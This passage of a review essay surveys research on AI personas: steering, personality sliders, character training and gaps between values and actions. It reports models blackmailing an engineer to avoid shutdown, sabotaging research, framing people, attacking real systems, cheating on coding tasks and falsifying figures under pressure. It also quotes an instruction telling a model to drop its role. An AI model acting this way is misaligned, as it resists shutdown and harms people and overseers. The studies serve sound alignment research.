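| Where the directions came from | Trait descriptions, task instructions and the model's own choices | Opposite reactions to the same situation, screened for their effect on answers |
| What counted as behaviour | The number of cards or pumps, with no reasoning first | Advice chosen after written reasoning, and accuracy on social tasks |
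| Self-report | Two questionnaires | None |
| Comparison | Random directions | No steering, a persona prompt and a cruder direction |
| Models | Four, with 7 to 8 billion parameters | One, with 8 billion parameters |

Screening is probably an important difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues kept only features that had already changed the model's answers about how it would behave, and advice about a described situation is fairly similar to those answers. Kocielnik and colleagues used the direction they derived from the descriptions without screening it this way. The concreteness of the text is a less likely explanation, because the description of a person betting on a single hand of cards is as concrete as that of a driver stuck in traffic.

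Written reasoning may also matter. If a steered model writes a few anxious sentences before choosing, those sentences become part of its input and could carry the trait into its decision. In the card task, the researchers read the choice directly from the next-token probabilities, so the model wrote no reasoning first.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an internal feature linked to a trait can change choices in described situations. They gave no self-report questionnaire, so their study can't show whether the gap between self-description and action disappeared. Researchers could connect the two studies by using the same screening to find a feature for risk-taking, then testing it on both DOSPERT and the card task.

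### Sliders in place of numbers

Steering could also provide a different kind of personality dial, in which the number sets the strength of an internal change and never appears in the prompt. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, built one for each Big Five trait, mainly in Llama-3-8B. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish activations for high-trait text from those for low-trait text, then used the classifier's weights as the steering direction.

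Several sliders at once tend to interfere. The first direction shifts the activations, so the second classifier has to work on activations unlike any it saw in training. The researchers therefore trained each new classifier partly on activations that the earlier sliders had already shifted. They tested the result on a profile with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
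|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Sliders trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sliders trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a sharp rise is a sign that the writing is becoming incoherent. Hoppe and colleagues limited each slider to settings that raised perplexity by less than 50 per cent and lowered a separate measure of text quality by less than 25 per cent. The combined profile came close to both limits, raising perplexity by 46 per cent and lowering quality by 23 per cent. Scores on two tests of general ability stayed the same.

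GPT-4 produced the trait scores by rating short written answers to the 44-item questionnaire. A model that writes "I'm a chatty person" is describing itself, so the scores measure self-description, although Hoppe and colleagues describe them as a measure of actual behavioural tendencies. Self-description is the kind of output that trait directions change most easily.

They also report little interference with other traits, though one of their examples suggests some. When asked whether it has few artistic interests, a question about openness, the unsteered model says that it isn't particularly interested in art or music. The steered model gives an extraverted answer instead, saying that it is "a total diva" who has to be the star of the show.

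A larger model gave less control. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then fitted a straight-line relationship between the characters' trait scores and the model's activations:

trait score = w · a + b,

where a is the activations and w, the direction for the trait, has one weight for each number in a. Unlike a simple contrast between high and low, this uses all the scores in between, so it might be expected to give a smoother dial.

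The directions were good at detecting personality, separating adjectives linked to the high end of a trait from those linked to the low end, but they were much weaker at controlling it. The text stayed coherent at doses between −0.4 and 0.4 and became gibberish beyond that range. (The other studies use different units, so their doses can't be compared directly with these.) When the model had to pick five of ten statements about extraversion to describe itself, its choices changed in uneven steps as the dose rose.

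When the prompt described an extraverted character, adding the direction had no effect, and the model picked extraverted statements at every strength. In open-ended tasks, such as replying to an unhappy customer, Frising and Balcells saw little change. This may be partly because they added the direction only at the last token of the input, while Hoppe and colleagues added theirs at every token the model wrote. Still, a developer who combined this kind of slider with a persona file might find that only the file had any effect.

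### Blending two prompts

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, left the activations alone and changed the model's output probabilities. They ran the model with two opposite prompts, one for each end of a trait, and combined the two sets of probabilities for the next token. The simplest version is a weighted average:

P = λ × P(high) + (1 − λ) × P(low).

This can fail to produce a moderate character. Suppose the generous prompt always gives away $50 and the selfish prompt always gives $0. An even mixture would give $50 half the time and $0 the other half, and never $25. The researchers did find that mixtures tended to jump between extremes. They preferred a version that starts from the high-trait prompt and exaggerates or reverses its difference from the other one:

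P = softmax(P(high) + λ × (P(high) − P(low))),

where softmax turns the results back into probabilities.

On Big Five questionnaires, scores correlated with the intended levels at 0.69 for openness, 0.70 for agreeableness, 0.73 for neuroticism and 0.83 for both conscientiousness and extraversion. In the dictator game, the model decided how much of $100 to share with a coworker. This test used traits from HEXACO, a six-trait personality framework. The amount shared correlated with the setting at 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. In studies of people, the correlations for these three traits fall in the same order.

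This is better evidence about behaviour than the slider experiments, because the model made a choice with imaginary money at stake. However, the honesty prompts were closely related to the task. One line tells the model that it never takes advantage of others, which is close to telling it to share.

The method may also have done little blending. If the second formula is applied to the model's raw scores, as is usual with softmax, λ = 0 gives the plain high-trait prompt and λ = −1 the plain low-trait prompt. In the dictator game, Yeh and colleagues used settings from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. Under this interpretation, none lay between the two prompts, and all but one exaggerated one end or the other. The questionnaire settings ran from −10 to 0, so a value that suits one test may not suit another. The researchers also varied only one trait at a time, so it is unclear whether several such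 settings would work together.

### Which explanations survive

Kocielnik and colleagues started with three possible explanations for the gap between self-description and action. A model might use different internal representations for describing itself and for acting. It might use the same representation but translate it differently into ratings and actions. Or the gap might be an artefact of the tests, because a questionnaire and a game start the model in different states.

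Their results count against a simple form of the last explanation, in which the trait is not active during the game, because the added direction was present in both tests and only the self-reports changed. But the model reads personality statements in one test and the rules of a card game in the other, and this context could determine what the same direction does. The second explanation therefore remains possible too.

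The evidence for separate representations is that the directions that changed behaviour were almost at right angles to those that changed self-report. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed whatever the two sets of directions had in common, the effects kept 92 to 102 per cent of their size. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because different directions can have the same effect. The researchers cite a search that found more than 800 directions, all at right angles to one another, that make a model write code, but that doesn't mean the model has 800 separate representations of writing code.

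Directions that look separate where they enter the model seem to depend on some of the same processing later. When the researchers removed other directions for the same kind of output from the activations at every layer, the behavioural effect of the model's own choices fell to 40 per cent and the self-report effect of the Big Five descriptions fell to 32 per cent.

All of these experiments fit a more modest explanation, that a direction mostly changes the kind of output it came from. Directions from descriptions of people change self-descriptions, directions from card choices change card choices, and directions from reactions to situations change advice about situations. This also agrees with the prompt experiments, where naming the kind of choice worked better than naming a broad trait. It would explain why raising a trait score can easily change questionnaire answers but have little effect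 on a decision that the trait's definition doesn't mention, although none of these experiments put a trait score into a prompt.

It is unknown how far these findings apply to the models most developers use. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give to outsiders, and nearly all the evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Frising and Balcells used a 70-billion-parameter model but gave it no behavioural task. In Han and colleagues' earlier study, larger models' self-reports matched their behaviour somewhat better, so the gap may shrink as models get larger. The balloon results are particularly uncertain, because the models rarely answered with a bare number and the scores are based on about 4 per cent of the probability. Both risk tasks also consisted of single decisions, whereas a working agent makes many in sequence and can reason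 before each one.

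## Character trained into the model compared with character written in a prompt

Activation steering and persona prompts work only while they are being applied. Character training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so the character needs no prompt. AI companies already do this. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have and plays a large part in their training, though the company says Claude's behaviour may not always match it. When researchers added instructions to drop the role, a trained character usually persisted better than a prompted one. There is less evidence that character training affects an agent's actions more than prompting does.

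### How to train a character

Companies publish few details of their methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built an open version. They gave eleven characters to each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The characters included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding answers. The procedure has five steps:

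1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers many user messages in character. The small model answers the same messages without it.
3. The small model trains on these pairs of answers and learns to favour the one in character.
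4. The partly trained model writes about itself. Ten prompts, one of which asks for a Wikipedia-style biography, produce 1,000 texts each. It also has 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself.
5. The model trains on these 12,000 texts.

Step 3 uses direct preference optimisation. For each pair of answers, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]),

where A is the answer in character, B is the ordinary answer, p is the probability the model now gives an answer and p₀ the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the difference counts. At the start nothing has changed, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.63. The model therefore learns to move away from its old manner as well as toward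 the new one.

The self-written texts add details that the constitution leaves out. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and then listed its guiding principles. The teacher's answers to ordinary messages would rarely include such details.

The teacher in step 2 is a model with a persona in its prompt. This kind of character training makes the prompted behaviour the student's default, so the student may well inherit any mistake the teacher makes about a trait.

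### Telling the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues compared trained characters with characters set by a system prompt or by steering. Each model answered 500 messages, then answered them again with each of eight added instructions to stop playing a character. One instruction included the words "Ignore any notions of role-play". A classifier, trained on answers from all the methods without these instructions, then predicted which of the eleven characters each new answer came from. If a model had gone back to sounding like a generic assistant, the classifier would usually be wrong.

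Prompted characters broke most easily. Steered characters held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters held up best on average, and the full training procedure worked better than preference training alone.

This test favors trained models because a prompted model has conflicting instructions, one to play a character and a later one to stop, and it often follows the later one, while a trained model has no role in its prompt to drop. The result shows which character the model falls back on when a user asks for its real self. Most users never ask, and the result doesn't show that a prompted character would fade sooner in ordinary use. Some developers may prefer a persona that users can turn off.

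In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual assistant style, and the trained model then replied to the message "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only (distillation) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Preference training and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

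Models with the full training usually returned to character immediately after an answer that lacked it, which is what a developer worried about drift would want. But the researchers didn't run this test on prompted models, so a persona file might do equally well. The test also used only one follow-up message, so the result may not hold in longer conversations.

### Style, preferences and side effects

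A classifier can recognise a poetic assistant by its metaphors without detecting anything about its values. Maiya and colleagues describe their training as changing "manner over content", and their example fits this. When a user asked where to buy steroids, none of the trained Llama models they quote said where, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone. The tests didn't include decisions with consequences, such as whether to approve a refund, and all three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

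Another test measured preferences without asking the models to describe themselves. Each prompt offered two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and the model had to adopt one without saying which. A judge model inferred the choice from the answer, and 25,000 of these judgements were used to give each trait a chess-style rating. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' preferences more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. It also made them less likely to choose opposing traits. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the in-character training answers, so a peculiarity in how it interprets "supportive" could affect both the training and the score.

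A judge also found the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted models' answers 89 per cent of the time for Llama and 93 per cent for Qwen, but only 57 per cent for Gemma. Training may therefore help less when a model already plays a prompted character well.

Training also had side effects. Maiya and colleagues report that only the misaligned character noticeably changed general ability, but their Qwen results show other changes. The "flourishing" character is supposed to tell hard truths, yet it lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent. The loving character lowered it to 47.4. Both characters raised Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, from 59.5 to about 70.

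### The same character, prompted and trained

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, looking at choices rather than style. They wanted agents that avoid gambling with resources. They hoped that such an agent, even if its goals were bad, would prefer modest pay for cooperating with people to a small chance of seizing much more.

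Their constitutions included a number for how cautious to be. The agent should value x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

This formula gives every gamble a price, the sure sum that the agent would find equally good:

price = −100 × ln(average of e^(−0.01x)).

For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, and the price is $38. The agent should choose the flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. A 75 per cent chance of $600 has a price of about $138, so an agent that preferred a sure $5 would be far too cautious.

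The teacher was a frozen copy of the model being trained, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered messages about 960 uncertain situations, from personal finance to charity grants, without the constitution. The teacher then calculated how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer, and training moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The training messages did not include menus of options with exact probabilities, which the main test used.

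With the constitution in the prompt, all four models made the intended choice at similar rates. After training, and without the prompt, the two Gemma 4 models almost matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less. Training at best nearly equalled a prompt in the main test, but it had the benefit that the character no longer depended on one.

Results were different when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the decision, for example by having the model act through a tool call or by replacing probabilities with words like "likely". The best trained version of each Qwen model beat its prompted teacher, making the right choice 90 per cent of the time for one model and 95 per cent for the other. But these are the best of twelve versions trained on different constitutions, and each kind of test had only 64 to 70 questions, so a typical version would probably do worse.

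The trained models didn't always learn the intended strength of a trait. The larger Gemma model learned to be cautious, but it was too cautious on every question in a test with gambles where the two options were almost equally good. Numeric personality settings in prompts have a similar problem, since they often move a score in the right direction by the wrong amount.

Wording also mattered during training. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, every model also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over larger later ones. Training an agent to be careful with money could therefore also make it short-sighted.

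### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested character training on much larger changes in conduct. In fictional tests, some of its Claude 4 models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. One measure was the average rate of bad behaviour in three scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

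| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

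Training on good examples alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. To get answers that included reasons, the researchers added a short character description to the system prompt while the model wrote the answers, then removed it before training. The description told the model, among other things, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception.

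The advice data are the best evidence that a trained character can carry over to new situations. The model was trained only to discuss a user's dilemma, then tested in situations where it faced the dilemma itself and could act using tools. The result depended on the quality of the advice, which Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

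Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit, with situations unlike the three test scenarios. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result as much as training on advice did, but it didn't reduce misalignment in the audit.

Training on text without user conversations also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chat examples. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

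These experiments compare different kinds of training but don't include a model that only has the constitution in its prompt, so they can't show how much better training is than a prompt. The 19 per cent blackmail rate is also still high.

### When the training doesn't carry over

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after many attempts and also found that the obvious method carried over badly. Lindsey was judging training in general, after further incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people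 and systems.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a weaker result from training on stories. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On agentic tests, such as whether the model cheats on an impossible coding task, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

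In the chat tests, even the copy trained on bad examples behaved at least as well as the copy with no extra documents, so some of the benefit may come from exposure to the topic of AI safety, regardless of how the stories end. In a blackmail test, the copy trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, which agrees with Anthropic's result. Anthropic's methods combine documents with examples of good conduct. These copies had no safety training, which may explain why so little carried over to the agentic tests.

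In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable, so the examples didn't show which motive was correct. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

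They then changed 164 of the training examples, or 2 per cent, to favour profit over the charter, and repeated the training. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but its answers in conversation endorsed the charter about as often as before. A trained character can therefore show the same gap between self-description and behaviour that is familiar from persona prompts. In a related experiment, a different model that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the profitable option.

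Some of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but not in the examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Describing a character therefore helps in situations the examples don't cover, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues note that their methods may differ from those that companies use.

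### Longer jobs

*OSPD* (2026) compared training methods in role-play conversations of up to 60 turns. A model scored their consistency with the assigned persona:

| Training method | After 10 turns | After 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| The model's own long conversations (OSPD) | 88.2 | 83.0 |

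The methods look similar at the start and very different by the end. According to the paper, a model trained on its own 40-turn conversations learns to recover from small lapses, while in the other models the lapses build up. Training can evidently slow persona drift, but these models also had a brief persona description in the prompt. The comparison is therefore between ways of training a model to follow a prompt, and doesn't show how well a trained character would last without one.

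Prompted characters can also affect a long series of decisions. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that traded Apple or Tesla shares over 102 days of real market data while playing an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. The persona changed the pattern of trades in all 24 comparisons with a model that had none, but the behaviour was often exaggerated. As an overconfident investor, Gemini 2.5 Flash bought Tesla every day in all five runs, whatever the news. GPT-5.4-mini's results with the same persona, by contrast, varied widely from run to run. Each day's prompt repeated the persona and included only a short summary of past results, so the study didn't test whether the persona would fade over a long conversation.

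Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,202 examples of what each investor would do. When the fine-tuned model played the loss-averse investor, it held its position almost every day, probably because holding was the action in most of that persona's examples. The examples paired market signals with actions and included no self-description or reasons, so this tests imitation more than character training. Still, it shows that training can produce a caricature, just as a prompt can.

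### The default a model returns to

Character training changes a model's default behavior. In the long conversations studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models given a persona in the prompt gradually behaved more like they do without one. If training has already given the model the desired character, this drift should do less harm, because the model is moving toward that character. None of the studies above tested this directly. It also assumes that the default is stable, but Ding and colleagues found that trained defaults can drift too in long coding sessions.

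One reason may be that the usual assistant is a vague character. Ko and Geiping describe the blogger Nostalgebraist's argument that training doesn't fully specify the assistant's character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from the rest of its training data. Training on a constitution and thousands of texts the model wrote itself should leave fewer gaps.

Training gives a model one default character, but different jobs can need different characters. If the invented shop trained its model to be generous, its purchasing desk would need either a second model or a prompt that overrides the trained character. The more effective the training, the harder the character would be to override.

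A persona file can also weaken a trained character by accident. In a research-sabotage scenario run by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly much more often under other names than as "Claude". They suspect that the model partly detaches from its trained character and follows its predictions of how an AI in a story would act. Their later training didn't fully close this gap, and even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The experiment changed only the name, but a typical SOUL.md can also supply a history and a temperament. A developer who writes one should repeat any safety tests with the file loaded, because results for the model under its own name may not apply.

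## Stated values, written specifications and conduct

Some developers write values into prompts the same way as traits, with lines such as "honesty: 0.8". This is a declared value, one that a developer gives an agent by stating it in words or numbers. Getting an agent's values wrong is more serious than getting most personality traits wrong. For example, 0.8 could mean that a shop's agent lies to one in five customers, which the shop could not accept, though it could tolerate an agent that chats too much.

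### What "honesty: 0.8" leaves undefined

In the simulated world *TerraLingua*, each agent has an honesty score between −1 and 1. The researchers describe a low scorer as "calculating, status-seeking" and a high scorer as "sincere, modest, fair-minded". This scale covers more than everyday honesty, since a modest, fair-minded agent could still tell a white lie.

An honesty setting, like an agreeableness score, has no fixed unit or comparison group. On TerraLingua's scale, 0 is the midpoint, while on a scale from 0 to 1 it is the minimum. A developer who copied "honesty: 0" from a program that uses the first scale to one that uses the second could turn a moderately honest agent into a very dishonest one.

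TerraLingua drew the first agents' honesty scores evenly from the whole range, so a score of 0.8 was higher than about 90% of them. Agents pass slightly altered scores to their offspring, so after some generations 0.8 could be the average or the highest score. The scale is also not calibrated against how honest people are.

Even with an agreed scale, an honesty setting of 0.8 rather than 0.4 could mean that the agent is honest more often, that it is more candid each time, or that it gives honesty more weight relative to its other values. Suppose the invented shop sells a jacket that keeps out showers but not heavy rain, and a customer asks whether it will do for a week of hiking in storms. The agent's prompt contains "honesty: 0.8" and "loyalty to the shop: 0.9".

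| Reading of 0.8 | What the agent does | Result for ten customers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: honest in 80 per cent of cases | Usually admits that the jacket will leak, but sometimes calls it waterproof | Eight hear the truth and two hear a lie |
| Strength: mostly but not fully candid | Praises the jacket for showery weather and leaves out heavy rain | All ten get a true but misleading answer |
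| Priority: honesty counts for 0.8 against other values | Puts loyalty first and calls the jacket waterproof | All ten hear a lie |

If the developer lowers loyalty to 0.7, the agent that reads the numbers as priorities will tell all ten customers the truth, although its honesty setting hasn't changed. This assumes the agent compares the two numbers directly. If it instead multiplies each number by what is at stake, it might tell a small lie to make a large sale but not a large lie to make a small one.

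### A number with a defined meaning

A developer can avoid this problem by using numbers that determine a choice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did so with medical decisions. A model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and the prompt specified how bad each kind of mistake was. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

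diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring.

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness, p, is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At p = 0.6 the expected losses are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose.

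Yamin and colleagues asked each model separately for its probability and its decision, then calculated which costs would best explain the decisions. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout were fairly consistent in their choices, but all of them struggled to describe the costs their decisions implied and to adopt costs given in a prompt. Unlike "honesty: 0.8", a defined number lets a developer measure how far the agent's behavior is from the specified value, but it doesn't ensure that the agent follows it.

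### Do models choose what they endorse?

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that seven models endorsed with the actions they chose. It covered 56 values, taken from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in 132 settings that each paired one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria. In one task, the model rated how far it agreed with a value in a given setting. In the other, it chose between two described actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting, depending on the model.

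The paper's main score, F1, makes the gap look larger. It was 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, and 0.18 for the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo. This version of F1 leaves out values that a model both endorses and acts on, which are the majority. If a model endorses and acts on 80 values out of 100, rejects 5 in both tasks and contradicts itself on 15, it is consistent 85 per cent of the time, but its F1 is (2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 15) = 0.40.

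The models also erred in different directions. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing against it in 903 of 1,106 mismatches. Some mismatches are debatable. In one, a model endorsed loyalty to a religious group but, as many loyal people would, chose to publicly criticise members when it disagreed with them instead of giving "unwavering support".

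How closely a model's stated values match its choices depends strongly on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then choose in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the value rankings from the two tasks correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences dropped out of the ranking. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many of their correlations fell to around zero or below, because few clear choices remained.

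*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) followed up the study by Shen and colleagues, replacing the fixed options with free advice. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models which of ten values they would encourage when advising a particular user, then had them write the advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning. Agreement between the stated values and the immediate advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0.3. Reasoning before writing lowered the score by about 0.04 in three models and raised Gemini's by 0.02.

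The gap is still there in a newer model, though the scoring probably exaggerates it. Good advice seldom touches on ten values, and the researchers scored any value it left out as neutral. A model that favours kindness would therefore lose points for answering a question about a lease without touching on kindness.

### Acting against a judgement under pressure

It is more worrying when a model judges an action wrong and then takes it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works at a hospital that will lose a bonus unless its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, and Dana may lose the job too. The true average is 38 minutes. When OLMo-3-7B read about Dana in the third person, it consistently judged that Dana should enter 38. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

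OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. The comparison is slightly unfair because the model reasoned in writing before judging but had to choose its action with a single letter. However, the same difference was present in matching scenarios without the pressure, where the model contradicted itself less often.

The later stages of training seem to decide whether a model has this problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had it. Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same Llama 3.1 weights, showed no detectable gap, and neither did Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-OSS-20B. These are all small models, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

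In the two models whose choices differed from their judgements, reasoning about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Rakshit and colleagues, whose models reasoned before writing open-ended advice rather than before making one clear choice. But reasoning also pushed models toward following written rules, whether or not the rules protected anyone. It moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward obeying an approval rule even when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present.

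Judgement and action may also depend on partly different processing. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports cases in three model architectures where a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it. Internal changes that strongly altered the judgement only weakly affected the preference, much like the personality directions that changed self-reports but not card choices.

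A mismatch isn't always a failure, though. In the healthcare decisions in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models held patients responsible for harm they had caused themselves but declined to make them bear the cost. The gap widened when the models reasoned more. The paper attributes it to a second norm, fairness. A developer who trained the inconsistency away might get a model that punishes patients for their habits.

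All of these tests use short, invented situations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test, but often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked about it separately.

### When a setting for tone changes conduct

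A developer can also change an agent's conduct without mentioning values. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, gave models Big Five personas built from adjectives, such as "extremely messy" and "extremely careless" for low conscientiousness. They compared each model's scores with and without the persona on TruthfulQA, ETHICS (moral judgement), WMDP (knowledge that could help someone build weapons), MMLU (general knowledge) and a sycophancy test.

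| Persona | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | Safety tests: down 20 to 40 in three models |
| High conscientiousness | ETHICS, questions about duties: GPT-4.1 up 3.5, Llama 3 70B up 6.9 |
| High extraversion | TruthfulQA: GPT-4.1 down 4.6, Llama 4 down 6.8, Llama 3 down 9.4 |
| High neuroticism | ETHICS, everyday morality: Llama 3 70B down 10.5 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism | ETHICS, everyday morality: GPT-4.1 down 26.4, Llama 3 70B down 22.0 |
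| All five traits medium | TruthfulQA: GPT-4.1 up 3.9 |

The largest effect, from low conscientiousness, is the hardest to interpret because the same setting also caused substantial drops on MMLU. A model playing an "extremely careless" person will probably get many kinds of questions wrong. The paper's conclusion that capability stayed "largely intact" doesn't fit those drops. It fits the three-trait persona better, since MMLU fell by less than 3 points there, although it is odd that the score fell so little when that persona also included low conscientiousness. The paper also counts lower WMDP scores as a loss of safety, but a model that gets more questions about weapons wrong is, if anything, safer. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they measure a model's answers more than its actions.

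Extraversion is the more practical concern. A shop might raise it just to make its agent livelier, and if these results carry over, the agent would also repeat more falsehoods. Fitz and colleagues suggest this happens because extraversion in people is associated with managing how others see them, but they didn't test that explanation.

A simpler reason for such off-target effects is that trait words describe conduct as well as manner. The adjectives for low conscientiousness, which a developer might choose for a relaxed style, include "irresponsible" and "negligent" as well as "messy". A developer who only wants that style can ask for short, informal sentences instead. The experiment used extreme adjectives and no numbers, so it can't show how much effect a setting of 60 or 70 would have, but even the medium personas changed some scores.

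### Following a published specification

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution state dozens of principles instead of a single number. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models against these two documents and a set of rules from Google. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement in the documents, and other models judged the answers. When each company's own models judged the answers, Anthropic's models followed their document 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

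These figures don't make a fair ranking, because the documents differ. Google's rules were written in 2022 for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. The researchers also selected prompts to draw out bad answers as well as good ones, so models probably do better in ordinary use.

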